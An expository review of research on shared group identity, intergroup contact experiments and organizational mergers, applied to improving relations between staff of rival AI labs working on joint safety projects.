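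Richard Crisp and colleagues sometimes used a strongly worded text to make people think of the larger group. Stone and Crisp (2007), in *Superordinate and Subgroup Identification as Predictors of Intergroup Evaluation*, gave a version of it to British students. The text described a possible merger of Britain into a "United States of Europe" and the view that British people should give up outdated ideas of their special status. Such wording might offend anyone, but Stone and Crisp report that in the earlier experiments a single label naming the larger group had the same effects as the text. If so, even a mild phrase such as "the AI safety community" might put off an employee deeply attached to lab A.

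The British students also reported how strongly they identified with Britain and with Europe. They then said how good they would feel about working in a mainly British or a mainly French team, and how much they would want its leader to be British or French. Stone and Crisp subtracted each student's score for the French from the score for the British to measure bias, and estimated how it varied with the two identities:

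bias = 0.43 × British identification − 0.39 × European identification

All three quantities are measured in standard deviations, the usual spread of scores. A student one standard deviation above average in British identification alone would have a predicted bias 0.43 standard deviations above average. For a student equally far above average in both British and European identification, the figure would be only 0.04, because their effects on the prediction nearly cancel out. Among these 85 students, those who felt more European thought better of the French but no worse of the British. By analogy, a company could make its staff fairer without weakening their loyalty to it, provided their loyalty to a wider safety community also grew.

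That lesson has two problems. First, the study measured identification but did not change it, so open-mindedness may have made some students both feel more European and like the French more. Second, in later experiments Stone and Crisp found that European identification predicted less bias only when something had drawn students' attention to Europe, whereas British identification predicted more bias either way. Employees see their own company's name every day but may think about the wider safety community only at a conference or during a joint project.

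The contrast with the 1989 results probably depends partly on how much the original groups mattered to participants. In *Crossed categorization in common ingroup contexts*, Crisp, Walsh and Hewstone (2006) reported that introducing a common group changed how people rated others when the original groups were unimportant to them, but not when those groups were important. The tasks also differed, since Gaertner's trios solved a problem together, while Hornsey and Hogg's participants did a task that involved no interaction. A shared label may provoke people who would have accepted the same identity after an hour of useful joint work, but these experiments don't test this.

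The results suggest that organizers of a joint project should call its members "safety researchers from labs A and B" and avoid asking them to forget their employers. However, people in the other group may not welcome a dual identity. Dovidio and colleagues describe an experiment in which White students at Colgate University watched an interview with a Black student. Those who heard him call himself primarily a Colgate student expressed less prejudice toward Black people than those who heard him call himself a Black Colgate student. Calling himself a Black Colgate student seemed to reduce prejudice no more than calling himself simply a Black person. Emphasizing both identities may reassure the person who holds them but still leave the listener thinking about the difference. Race in America is a much deeper division than employment at rival companies, so the reaction may be weaker between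 AI labs.

### What the projection experiments add

A shared identity could also backfire through ingroup projection. Wenzel and colleagues describe experiments with Germans that support two links in that process. A narrow picture of Europe encouraged participants to see Germany as typical of it, and arguing for that view increased their bias.

However, every participant was already thinking about Europe, so the experiments can't show that a shared identity makes relations worse than no shared identity. Hornsey and Hogg's experiments compared people who had a shared identity in mind with people who did not, and are stronger evidence of harm.

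The right remedy also depends on which explanation is correct. If lab A's staff feel that a common safety identity threatens to erase their own, reminding everyone of the separate labs should help. If they think lab A is the only real safety lab, the same reminder could give them another chance to say so, and they would instead need a broader idea of what a safety lab can be.

### Friendly contact and misplaced trust

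The experiments so far measured favoritism as a gap between ratings. In *The Irony of Harmony*, Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009) also compared people's expectations with what happened. They assigned participants to a group with more power or one with less, then brought the groups together to discuss either what they had in common or how they differed.

Members of the weaker group who had discussed common ground expected fairer treatment from the stronger group than those who had discussed differences, but the stronger group did not treat them as fairly as they expected. Discussing common ground had improved their opinion of the stronger group but made that opinion less accurate, much like the invented staff who came to overrate their rival.

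Staff at a small AI lab might make the same mistake after a pleasant workshop with a much larger competitor. They might expect the larger lab to share its testing tools or publish unwelcome results, and check less carefully whether it did. Talking about differences might protect them, for example in a workshop session on what each company stands to gain and which decisions its researchers do not control.

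The researchers found a related pattern in a survey of Israeli Arabs. Those who reported more positive contact with Jews saw Jews as fairer, and those who saw Jews as fairer were less supportive of social change toward equality. A survey can't show that contact caused these views, since people who already saw Jews as fair may have sought more contact.

Reimer and Sengupta (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact*, combined 98 studies of 213,085 members of disadvantaged groups to examine how common this pattern is. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a method that gives a desired result. People with more contact perceived slightly less injustice. The correlation was −0.07, which means that contact accounts for about half of one percent of the variation in perceived injustice. The correlations were −0.06 for collective action,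 such as protest, and −0.07 for support for policies to repair past wrongs. Depending on the outcome, between 25 and 36 percent of the studies found a link in the opposite direction.

Reimer and Sengupta caution that these links may have explanations other than friendly contact making people complacent. People who have more good encounters with an advantaged group may also have fewer bad ones, and people with more bad encounters tend to support change more strongly. Once the researchers controlled for bad encounters, good ones no longer predicted any of the three outcomes.

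The meta-analysis makes a large, general loss of vigilance unlikely. It does not directly contradict the laboratory result, because seeing less injustice in society is different from expecting too much of the people one has just met. What those people say also seems to matter. Shum and colleagues (2025) report that when the partner from the advantaged group openly condemned the inequality, friendly contact did not reduce people's willingness to act against it, and sometimes increased that willingness. An engineer from a large lab who frankly described its failings might likewise make a smaller lab's staff friendlier without making them naive.

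### Replications and combined estimates

There appears to be no preregistered replication of the 1989 or 1990 experiment, and no meta-analysis devoted to recategorization alone. This matters because some of the 1989 results were statistically fragile. For example, students in the one-group condition rated former outsiders higher, with a p-value just below 0.043. If the treatment had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 4 percent of the time, which is close to the 5 percent limit psychologists usually set.

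The closest thing to a meta-analysis is *Prejudice Reduction* (Paluck, Porat and colleagues, 2020), which reviewed experiments from 2007 to 2019. It grouped 59 experiments on social categorization, including attempts to give people a common identity or to make outsiders seem more varied or less stereotypical. On average, these interventions reduced prejudice by 0.37 standard deviations. If employees' ratings of a rival lab had a standard deviation of one point, an effect that size would raise the average rating by a little over a third of a point.

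| Social categorization experiments | Number | Average effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| All | 59 | 0.37 |
| In a laboratory | 42 | 0.44 |
| Online | 16 | 0.22 |
| With at least 78 people receiving the treatment | 5 | 0.31 |

The last row should be the most reliable, because small studies more easily produce large effects by luck and journals tend to publish the ones that do. But its estimate comes from only five studies and has a standard error of 0.15, so the plausible range runs from about 0.02, which is almost no effect, to 0.60, which is a substantial one.

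Paluck and colleagues found clear signs of publication bias throughout the field. Across all methods of reducing prejudice, the smallest fifth of studies had an average effect of 0.61 and the largest fifth only 0.19. Projecting this trend, they estimated that the average effect in an extremely large study would be zero. That projection may be too pessimistic for any particular method, but it is a good reason to treat 0.37 as an upper estimate.

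Paluck and colleagues also excluded the research most similar to competition between AI labs. They wanted to study hostility toward social groups, so they left out bias that does not necessarily involve hostility, including rivalry between universities. Their average therefore describes attitudes toward groups such as ethnic minorities and immigrants. Zhu and colleagues note that the benefits of a common identity can be short-lived when the original division is as significant as race or religion. Divisions between employers may be easier to overcome, but nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of division.

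### From students to the staff of rival firms

College students made up nearly two-thirds of the samples in Paluck and colleagues' review, while only 2.2 percent of the studies involved people at work. Pechar and Kranton (2016), in *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination*, found that the minimal group experiments also relied too heavily on students and on white, middle-class Western participants.

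Short experiments with students can still establish cause and effect. The researchers decided how the trios would meet, so the differences in favoritism must have come from the arrangements or from chance. Professionals are unlikely to be completely immune to influences that work on students in ten minutes, but there are reasons to expect either a smaller or a larger effect at AI labs.

Lab employees chose their company, depend on it for their income and may own shares in it. In that respect they resemble Crisp's committed participants more than Gaertner's newly formed trios, so a call for unity is more likely to meet resistance. They also return to their own office when a joint project ends, which the students did not have to do in any comparable way. But a joint evaluation can last for weeks and give engineers a real problem that neither lab can easily solve alone. Results from a ten-minute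 task of ranking items such as a can of shortening may underestimate the effect of such a project.

Gaertner's students rated five people they had just met, whereas a lab employee judges a company of thousands, most of whom the employee will never meet. Lowe (2025) concludes in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* that contact changes attitudes toward the people one meets more than attitudes toward their group.

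There is some evidence that the pattern seen in the British students also holds among paid workers. Stone and Crisp cite a 2003 study by Jukka Lipponen and his colleagues, which found that shipyard workers who identified more strongly with their own subgroup were more biased in its favor, while those who identified more strongly with the larger group were less biased. But the shipyard workers already belonged to one larger workforce, whereas engineers at different AI labs work for competing companies.

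## Field experiments on contact between groups

Field experiments bring members of different groups together in classrooms, factories, barracks and sports teams, often for weeks, and then measure how they treat each other. They resemble a joint project between companies more closely than a ten-minute laboratory task does. Most of them test the effect of contact, not of a sense of belonging to one group, so they are better evidence on whether cooperation improves attitudes than on why.

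### How the estimated effect shrank

In 2006, Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies of about 250,000 people in 38 countries. On average, contact was associated with 0.43 standard deviations less prejudice, and they concluded that there was little need to demonstrate the general effect again. But *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) points out that only 5 percent of these studies were experiments. 71 percent were surveys, which can't separate the effect of contact from the tendency of less prejudiced people to seek it out.

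Paluck, Green and Green therefore kept only studies that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day after it began. They found 27. The average effect was 0.39, almost the same as before, and 24 of 27 comparisons favored contact. However, the larger studies tended to have smaller effects. A line fitted through the results gives:

effect = −0.014 + 2.09 × standard error

The standard error measures how far chance is likely to move a study's result, and it shrinks as more people take part. The expected effect would be about 0.40 in a study with a standard error of 0.2 and about 0.20 in one with a standard error of 0.1. In an infinitely large study it would be almost exactly zero, but that estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from −0.46 to 0.43.

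Publication bias, the tendency for statistically significant results to be published more easily, can produce this pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that contact reduces prejudice by 0.1 standard deviations and many research teams test it with 50 people in each group. Their standard error is 0.2, so a result has to reach about 0.39 to be significant. Only about 7 teams in 100 would get such a result, mostly by luck. If journals published only those results, readers would see an effect about four times too large, even if every team was honest. With 1,000 people in each group, a result has to reach only about 0.09 to be significant, so large studies can be published with much smaller effects.

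Researchers can make the problem worse by trying several outcomes or analyses and reporting only those that show an effect, which is known as p-hacking. Preregistration limits this because researchers publicly post their main outcomes before the experiment. A pre-analysis plan also sets out how they will analyze the data. Only three of the 27 experiments had such a plan. Their average effect was 0.016, compared with 0.451 for the rest. But three studies are too few to be conclusive, especially as they had little in common. They tested doorstep conversations about transgender people in Miami, computer classes for Christian and Muslim men in Nigeria, and shared rooms in the Norwegian army.

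Lowe later assembled a much larger set from the public registries, where experiments appear before anyone knows their results. Of 2,483 registrations, 53 met the criteria, and Lowe could find results for 41 of them. They covered 39,623 people in 23 countries. Lowe counted only outcomes that the researchers had named as primary in advance.

Contact alone had an average effect of 0.08, with a plausible range from 0.02 to 0.14. An experiment might isolate contact by comparing mixed sports teams with single-group teams, so that everyone plays the same sport. Bundled programs, which combine contact with something else such as job training, had an average effect of 0.13 compared with no program. A joint safety project would be a bundled program, because its participants would also learn new methods and see another company's tools. Lowe found no sign that smaller studies had larger effects, but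 the 12 experiments without results may include some disappointing ones.

The most recent review, Clochard (2026), *Reducing Prejudice: A Meta-Analysis and Experiment on the Contact Hypothesis*, covers 61 papers with more than 30,000 participants. The average effect is 0.29 across all studies and 0.15 among the registered ones. Clochard also applied two statistical corrections to the whole set. The first estimates what an infinitely precise study would find, and gives 0.24. The second leaves out significant favorable results as suspect and estimates the average from the rest, which gives 0.17.

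| Review | Studies | Average effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, mostly surveys | 0.43 |
| Paluck, Green and Green | 27 experiments | 0.39 |
| Paluck, Green and Green | The 3 with pre-analysis plans | 0.016 |
| Lowe | 25 preregistered experiments on contact alone | 0.08 |
| Lowe | 22 preregistered experiments on bundled programs | 0.13 |
| Clochard | 61 papers | 0.29 |
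| Clochard | The registered papers | 0.15 |

Lowe's two rows add up to more than 41 because some experiments allow both comparisons.

The last two reviews differ partly because more than 60 percent of Clochard's papers had no preregistration. Clochard and Lowe also took different numbers from the same experiments. Clochard used all of each article's main outcomes, and combined studies of contact alone with studies of programs that bundled contact with other components. When Lowe applied the stricter rules to 13 studies that also appeared in an earlier version of Clochard's review, the average was 0.04, compared with Clochard's 0.12.

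Lowe's averages would probably have been even lower without the seven online experiments, which had effects about 0.25 standard deviations larger than the others. Clochard included only in-person contact.

The best guess for a new program's effect is probably between 0.08 and 0.15, because the preregistered evidence is the least distorted and the uncertainty ranges of the two reviews overlap there. Lowe's model predicts that about three-quarters of future programs would improve relations, and that the effect of contact alone would nearly always fall between −0.2 and 0.35. A joint project between AI labs could therefore do some harm even if the average project helps.

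### Whether Allport's conditions matter

In Lowe's data, Gordon Allport's four conditions for effective contact (equal status, common goals, cooperation and support from authorities) do not identify the programs that work best. Fourteen in-person experiments on contact alone met all four conditions, and their average effect on attitudes and behavior toward the other group in general was 0.07. Among the ten that also lasted at least four hours, the average was 0.05. Neither figure differs reliably from zero.

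Some of these experiments involved intensive contact. In Norway, researchers randomly assigned soldiers to shared rooms for an eight-week boot camp, where everyone had the same rank, trained for the same goals and answered to the same officers. Living with ethnic minority soldiers improved recruits' opinion of immigrants' work ethic, but not their view of whether immigrants made Norway a better place to live. In a similar experiment, men who shared a room with women held more egalitarian attitudes afterwards, but the difference had disappeared six months later.

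Elwert, Keller and Kotsadam (2023), in *Rearranging the Desk Chairs*, tested a more ordinary form of contact by randomizing seating among 2,395 students in 39 Hungarian schools. Sitting closer to classmates from another ethnic group did not change discrimination against the minority. They conclude that in many everyday settings, contact may neither help nor harm. This gives AI labs reason not to expect much from shared offices or joint meetings.

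Most researchers claim that their contact experiments met Allport's conditions, so Clochard asked online participants to read descriptions of the experiments and rate how well each one met them, from 0 to 100. By their ratings, no experiment fully met any condition. An extra 10 points for common goals was associated with an effect about 0.07 standard deviations lower.

This does not mean that common goals do harm, because experiments with higher ratings for common goals may have differed in other ways, such as location or participants. Researchers who tested programs with weak common goals might also have published only when the effects were strong, though Clochard found the same pattern after adjusting for the studies' precision. Nearly all the programs had at least moderately shared goals, with ratings from 43 to 86, so the data can't show what happens when people have none. Clochard also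 tested many characteristics on only 209 outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely.

Experiments that vary one condition at random give better evidence, and they tend to support Allport. In a factory in West Bengal, Arkadev Ghosh randomly assigned Hindu workers to all-Hindu or mixed Hindu-Muslim production teams. Some jobs required constant coordination, while others let people work almost independently. Mixing tended to improve Hindus' attitudes toward Muslims only in the jobs that required coordination, even though it made those teams less productive. By analogy, a safety test in which each lab's engineers must wait for the other's results might be slower and more irritating than one that divides the work cleanly, but more likely to change what the engineers think of each other.

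Kenneth Greene and colleagues tested the effect of equal status in an experiment in Mexico. They had supporters of opposing political parties work together online for ten minutes, answering trivia questions and discussing whether people value friendship more than professional success. They told some pairs that both partners' answers would count equally toward their reward, and others that only one partner's would count. Both kinds of contact immediately increased tolerance, but only the effect of equal-status contact lasted. Researchers who question participants as soon as a joint project ends might therefore miss the effect of unequal roles.

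Lowe concludes from these experiments that the conditions help but do not guarantee a large effect.

### Teammates and opponents in Indian cricket

Lowe's *Types of Contact* (2021) is the experiment most relevant to rival companies, because it separates meeting outsiders as partners from meeting them as competitors. Lowe randomly assigned Indian men from different castes to cricket leagues or to a control group. Some players joined teams from their own caste and others joined mixed teams. Lowe also chose their opponents at random, so the share of opponents from other castes varied from player to player.

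Researchers at rival AI labs meet both as teammates, who share a goal, and as opponents, whose goals conflict. They may work together on a paper but compete for customers, staff and first place in published rankings.

The players spent about seven and a half hours with men from other castes, and Lowe measured the results about two weeks after the league ended. Playing alongside men from other castes led to more cross-caste friendships, less favoritism toward players' own caste and more efficient trade between castes. Men whose teammates all came from other castes picked about 50 percent more other-caste players for a future team.

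Playing against other castes, by contrast, generally reduced dealings between castes. Lowe estimated these effects less precisely and had not preregistered them, so they are weaker evidence than the results for teammates. But they fit the idea that competitive contact can reinforce a division.

Lowe also paid some players for their own performance, which gave teammates a reason to compete with each other, and others for their team's performance. Mixed teams improved relations about equally under both arrangements. If this applies to AI labs, researchers could compete for credit within a joint project without spoiling it, provided they still wanted the project to succeed.

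Lowe's experiment is a weaker guide to competition between the labs themselves, because the teammates did not go back to rival companies after each match. The results suggest that cooperation helps and competition hurts, but they can't show which effect would be larger if the same engineers worked together for a month and competed for the rest of the year.

### Christian and Muslim footballers in Iraq

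*Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) studied groups whose hostility had much deeper roots. When Islamic State captured Mosul in 2014, about 100,000 Christians fled to Iraqi Kurdistan. Many believed their Muslim neighbors had been complicit in the attacks.

Mousa recruited 42 amateur Christian football teams in two cities for two-month leagues. Every team had to accept three extra players. Mousa ranked the teams by how much their players thought they had in common with Sunni Arabs, paired teams with similar rankings, and randomly assigned one team in each pair to receive three Muslims and the other to receive three Christians. The two sets of newcomers were equally skilled, and league rules gave all players roughly equal time on the field, so the teams differed in the religion of their newcomers and not in whether they had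 gained good players.

The conditions were close to ideal for contact. Teammates had to cooperate to win, the sport gave them equal status, and local Christian leaders endorsed the leagues. The Muslim players had all fled Islamic State, an important experience they shared with their teammates.

Mousa measured behavior toward other players and toward Muslims outside the leagues. The table compares Christians who had Muslim teammates with those who did not.

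| Behavior | Effect of having Muslim teammates |
|---|---|
| Willing to join a mixed team next season | 13 percentage points higher |
| Voted to give a sportsmanship prize to a Muslim on another team | 26 percentage points higher |
| Trained with Muslims six months later | 49 percentage points higher |
| Attended a mixed dinner and dance | No detectable effect |
| Used a voucher at a restaurant in Muslim-majority Mosul | No detectable effect |
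| Gave a $1 payment to a neutral charity instead of a Christian one | No detectable effect |

The prize vote excluded players on the voter's own team, so the improvement spread beyond teammates to other Muslims in the league. The increase in training also went beyond old teammates staying together, since 15 percent of the mixed teams recruited additional Muslim players. But Mousa found no clear change in how Christians behaved toward Muslims outside the league. They also felt no more comfortable with Muslim neighbors and blamed Muslims no less for Christian suffering.

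Christians on mixed teams did score 0.43 standard deviations higher on an index of national unity, mainly because they agreed more strongly that dividing Iraqis into ethnic and religious groups is arbitrary. This index is the closest the experiment came to measuring a shared identity, but the higher scores did not bring a warmer view of Muslim neighbors. Similarly, engineers might finish a joint project convinced that company boundaries are arbitrary but still distrust the rival company.

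The limit on the spread of goodwill is somewhat less firm than the table suggests. Driving 40 minutes to eat in Mosul takes time and fuel and may be frightening, whereas voting for a fellow player takes almost no effort. Some of the difference between the two sets of results may therefore reflect how much each behavior demanded. Mousa also found that mixed teams that reached the final became more tolerant toward Muslim strangers, while success had little effect on teams without Muslims. That analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a joint project may improve the rivals' reputation more if it produces something its members are proud of.

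### From the people met to the whole group

The same difficulty appears across the preregistered experiments. Lowe examined experiments that measured both attitudes toward the other group in general and outcomes that included the people participants had met. Within these experiments, the effects on the general attitudes were between 0.14 and 0.20 standard deviations smaller. Only six experiments on contact alone and six on bundled programs allowed this comparison, but the gap is at least as large as the average effect of contact. In the cricket leagues, the average effect was 0.20 across all the outcomes Lowe counted, but only 0.05 on those about other castes in general.

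Clochard is more optimistic. In that review, contact improved opinions of the whole group, though it seemed to improve opinions of the people met slightly more. But only 29 of the 209 outcomes concerned the people met, and most came from different experiments. Lowe's comparison is more informative on this point because the same contact produced both results.

These results suggest that an engineer at lab A who spends a month with six engineers from lab B will think better of those six, but may judge lab B's next model, which hundreds of other people may have built, much as before.

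In an experiment by Anujit Chakraborty and colleagues, some Hindus worked with the same Muslim for six days and others with a different Muslim each day. Working with one person throughout created stronger social and economic ties. Only those who worked with six people changed their beliefs about Muslims in general, and even they did not behave differently toward Muslims they had not met. A lab that wants its staff to see a competitor more fairly might therefore rotate them through several of the competitor's teams, although long partnerships would probably produce better friendships.

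The content of a conversation may matter more than contact with a member of the other group. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla sent canvassers door to door in Florida for conversations of about ten minutes. Some canvassers asked residents to imagine transgender people's point of view, while others discussed recycling. The conversations about transgender people increased tolerance by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and whether the canvasser was transgender made little difference. Later experiments by the same researchers produced effects about half as large, which is still more than contact usually achieves. An AI lab could copy this approach without a joint project by asking its staff to work through a rival's reasons for a safety decision before criticizing it.

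The choice of comparison also affects how successful contact appears. Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren ran 16 weeks of computer classes for Christian and Muslim men in Nigeria. Men in mixed classes discriminated less than men in single-religion classes, but no less than men who took no class, because the single-religion classes had increased discrimination. Lowe did not find this to be common, since contact within one's own group had an average effect close to zero across five experiments. Still, if researchers compared a cross-lab project only with an intense project inside one company, the cross-lab project might appear to reduce bias when the other project had increased it. To distinguish the two, they would need a third group that carried on with its normal work.

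### Why company loyalty may be different

None of these reviews covers loyalty to an employer. Almost half of the experiments in Lowe's review concern ethnicity, caste, immigrants or refugees, and another 15 percent concern religion. People are usually born into these groups, whereas AI researchers choose their employer and can leave it for a rival. Some of the experiments also took place after wars or expulsions.

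The effect of contact seems to depend on the type of prejudice. When Paluck, Green and Green left out studies of prejudice against people with disabilities, the average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.20. Their review also contained no experiment on ethnic or racial contact among people over 25, an age group that includes many lab employees. Researchers have since studied more adults, and about half of the experiments Lowe reviewed had an average age above 25.

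Political parties may be a closer comparison, because people choose them and the parties disagree about policy while competing for power. Six of Lowe's seven online experiments brought political opponents together. In one, Americans either discussed the 2020 election by text message with a supporter of the other party or wrote an essay about it alone. Three days later, those who had talked felt 0.36 standard deviations less hostility toward the other party. This might mean that chosen loyalties are easier to soften than inherited ones, or it might reflect the setting, because nearly all the party experiments were online and nearly all the others were in person. Online participants may feel less anxious or more easily guess which answers the researchers want.

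Contact may also have a smaller effect at AI labs for other reasons. It can correct ignorance, but safety researchers may already read rival labs' papers and have friends who work there, so more contact would teach them less than it taught a Christian footballer who had avoided Muslims for years. Many researchers also have a financial interest in their employer's success, which a joint project would not remove.

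A more basic problem is that these experiments don't measure favoritism. Clochard notes that researchers typically ask White participants whether Black people can be trusted but don't ask the same question about White people. Without both answers, they can't tell whether or how much participants favor their own group. The researchers also count any warmer attitude as an improvement. By that standard, a program that moved staff from underrating a rival lab to overrating it would count as a success.

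### How many people a test at AI labs would need

Suppose researchers randomly assign some lab employees to a joint project and others to their usual work, then ask everyone to rate the rival lab's safety from 1 to 7. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an effect of 0.08 standard deviations would raise the average rating by 0.08 × 1.5 = 0.12 points, and an effect of 0.29 would raise it by about 0.44. If staff had underrated the rival by a full point, the smaller effect would correct about an eighth of the error and the larger one a little under half.

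Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 percent significance level. The number of people they need in each arm, meaning the project group or the comparison group, is approximately:

people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect² ≈ 15.7 ÷ effect²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. Because the formula squares the effect, halving the effect makes the required study four times as large.

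| Assumed effect | Standard deviations | Points on the rating scale | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowe, contact alone | 0.08 | 0.12 | About 2,450 |
| Lowe, bundled programs | 0.13 | 0.20 | About 930 |
| Clochard, registered studies | 0.15 | 0.23 | About 700 |
| Clochard, all studies | 0.29 | 0.44 | About 190 |

If a lab had a safety team of 200 people and all of them took part, a study with 100 in each arm could reliably detect only effects of about 0.40 standard deviations or more, which is larger than any in the table. If all nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had teams of that size and everyone took part, each arm would have 900 people. That would be almost enough to detect the effect of a typical bundled program, but far too few to detect Lowe's estimate for contact alone. The companies would also have to put 900 safety staff on projects with their competitors.

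Researchers could recruit fewer people if they asked for ratings both before and after the project, because they could then adjust for each person's starting opinion. If the two ratings had a correlation of 0.7, the study would need only about half as many people. But colleagues on the same project influence each other's opinions, so a group of ten provides less information than ten people working separately, and the study would need more people to make up for this.

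A realistic trial might have 25 people in each arm. Its result would have to reach about 0.55 standard deviations, or 0.83 points on the scale, to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.12 points, any significant improvement would overstate it roughly sevenfold or more. A company pleased with its joint project would still have a strong incentive to publish that result.

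## Studies of mergers, professions and cooperation between firms

Company mergers resemble the situation of AI lab employees more closely than schools or cricket leagues do. A merger joins two groups of working adults who chose their employers, built careers there and may have competed with each other. Management then tells them they belong to one organization.

However, employees of merged firms answer to the same chief executive and depend on the same profits, whereas engineers from rival labs would still be competitors after a joint project. A merger may also provoke more resistance than a joint project, because employees have to give up their old company for good.

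### Bank, hospital and airline mergers

For *Revisiting the Contact Hypothesis* (1996), Betty Bachman, Samuel Gaertner and their colleagues surveyed more than 200 American bank executives who had been through a merger. The executives said how well the merger had met Allport's conditions, such as equal status and cooperation. They also said which of the four pictures in the common ingroup identity model matched the merged bank, and rated people from both original banks.

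Executives who described better conditions were more likely to see the two banks' staff as a single group, and those who saw a single group showed less bias. This fits the model, but the survey can't show which caused which. An executive who already disliked the other bank's staff may have described the merger as unequal for that reason.

The results for dual identity were less encouraging. Executives who saw two subgroups within one group tended to show more bias, whereas students at a multi-ethnic high school who saw their school that way showed less. Gaertner and Dovidio explain this by saying that a merger is supposed to replace the old identities, so if people still notice them, the merger has not worked as intended. Nobody expects students to give up their ethnicity. A joint project between labs is more like the school, because each lab's engineers are supposed to remain part of that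 lab.

Merging companies usually differ in status. For *Employee adjustment to an organizational merger*, Terry, Carey and Callan (2001) surveyed 465 fleet staff of a newly merged airline about their identification with the new company, their job satisfaction and their well-being. The merger had the worst effects on employees of the lower-status airline, but they coped better if they thought opportunities in the new company were open to staff from both airlines. Among employees of the higher-status airline, the same belief was associated with lower well-being, perhaps because they had more to lose from open competition.

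Lower-status employees do not always react worst to a merger. *Employee adjustment to an organizational merger: Stress, coping and intergroup differences*, an earlier study of 662 staff at a merged airline, found that employees of the lower-status domestic partner reacted more positively than those of the international one. Employees' reactions may depend on what each side expects to gain.

Deborah Terry and Victor Callan studied favoritism more directly in *In-Group Bias in Response to an Organizational Merger* (1998), which looked at two hospitals that were about to merge. Staff of the lower-status hospital felt more threatened and showed more bias overall. The higher-status staff favored their own hospital on qualities tied to its standing, such as prestige, while the lower-status staff favored theirs on other qualities, such as good relations between colleagues.

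Employees of an AI lab with poor safety grades might likewise concede that a rival is better at testing but claim that their own lab is more open. Researchers who asked only about testing would miss this favoritism, so they would need to ask about several aspects of safety, including some on which employees could plausibly rate their own lab higher.

Mergers also affect how people take criticism, and joint safety evaluations produce mostly criticism. In two experiments on mergers, Liang and colleagues (2021) studied the intergroup sensitivity effect, the tendency to react worse to criticism from an outsider than to the same criticism from someone in one's own group. Participants saw criticism from the merger partner as less legitimate and less constructive, which explained their worse reaction. Lab A's staff might similarly dismiss a real flaw that lab B's engineers found in lab A's model.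 Joint testing could reduce this problem if each team first reproduced the other's findings, because the criticism would then also come from colleagues.

Managers do not necessarily have to suppress old loyalties to avoid such reactions. *Managing change after the merger*, a case study based on two rounds of interviews, describes an organization where strengthening the pre-merger identities improved relations between the groups and led people to identify more strongly with the merged organization. A single case can't show how often this would work, but it does show that old identities do not always hinder integration.

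### Loyalty to an employer and to a profession

AI safety researchers who see themselves as members of a profession already belong to a group larger than their company. In *Cosmopolitans and Locals* (1957), a study of a small American college, the sociologist Alvin Gouldner distinguished two kinds of staff. "Locals" were more loyal to the college and tended to compare themselves with colleagues there, while "cosmopolitans" were more committed to their specialty and more concerned with the opinion of experts elsewhere.

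At an AI lab, a local might measure success by how well the company's next model does, while a cosmopolitan might care more about whether researchers at other labs and universities respect the work. If the two loyalties compete, a lab that wants its employees to judge rivals more fairly would have to accept that they will be less devoted to the lab.

Later research mostly contradicts that trade-off. Jean Wallace's 1993 meta-analysis, *Professional and Organizational Commitment: Compatible or Incompatible?*, found that people who were more committed to their profession also tended to be more committed to their employer. A larger meta-analysis by Kibeom Lee, Julie Carswell and Natalie Allen in 2000 found the same, and also that the strength of the link depended on how compatible the profession and the employer were. For example, a nurse in a well-run hospital can serve both the profession and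 the hospital by doing the job properly.

For AI labs, this suggests that the two loyalties grow together as long as the company lets its safety researchers work to their own professional standards. They would conflict if managers wanted to release a model before those researchers thought the tests were complete. An average correlation across ordinary working conditions is weak evidence of which loyalty would win in such a dispute. The correlation may also arise partly because some people who enjoy their work report high commitment to everything.

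These studies measured commitment and did not ask people to judge rival employers. A professional who follows work at other labs may know enough to judge them fairly. But the same person could judge them unfairly through ingroup projection, which here means treating their own lab's methods as the standard for the whole profession. Employees who have worked at several labs may be less likely to do this.

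### People who deal with other groups

Most employees of a lab would never take part in a joint project. Those who did would be boundary spanners, people whose job requires them to represent their own group while cooperating with outsiders.

Richter, West and colleagues, in *Boundary spanners' identification, intergroup contact and effective intergroup relations* (2006), studied 53 work groups in five health care organizations. They measured how strongly each group's boundary spanners identified with their own group and with the wider organization, how much contact they had with other groups, and whether relations with those groups were harmonious and productive.

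The effect of loyalty to the group depended on loyalty to the organization. A simplified equation shows what this means:

effect of group loyalty on relations = a + b × loyalty to the organization

Suppose a is 0.1 and b is 0.3 (invented numbers), and loyalty to the organization is measured in standard deviations from the average. For a boundary spanner whose loyalty to the organization is one standard deviation above average, the effect of group loyalty is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, so a more devoted team member has better relations with other teams. For one whose loyalty to the organization is one standard deviation below average, the effect is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, and devotion to the team makes those relations worse.

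Richter and colleagues found only limited support for the idea that contact alone changed the effect of group loyalty. The link between group loyalty and good relations was strongest among boundary spanners who identified highly with the organization and had frequent contact with other groups. A hospital choosing someone to work with another ward would therefore do well to pick a person who is loyal to both their own ward and the hospital, and have them meet the other ward often.

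If the same holds between companies, lab A should look for engineers committed both to lab A and to the wider field of AI safety when it chooses whom to send to work with lab B. It should not send its least loyal engineers just because they seem most open to outsiders. But the health care teams belonged to one organization, with managers who could settle disputes and reward cooperation. A professional community has much less power over its members.

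Contact between organizations can also go badly. *From the outside in*, a 2011 study by Ramarajan and colleagues, surveyed 833 Dutch peacekeepers. Those who had more contact with other organizations on missions reported more problems with outside parties, including disagreements about work and clashes of culture. The contact may have caused the problems, or peacekeepers in difficult postings may have had to deal with more outsiders. A similar survey of lab staff would have the same ambiguity, because the engineers who speak to rivals most often may be those management sends to resolve disputes.

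### An identity based on working together

People tend to resist a larger identity when they feel it would erase their own group. In *Intergroup Leadership in Organizations* (2012), Hogg, van Knippenberg and Rast propose that leaders avoid this problem by encouraging each group to see its relationship with the other group as part of its own identity. They call this an intergroup relational identity.

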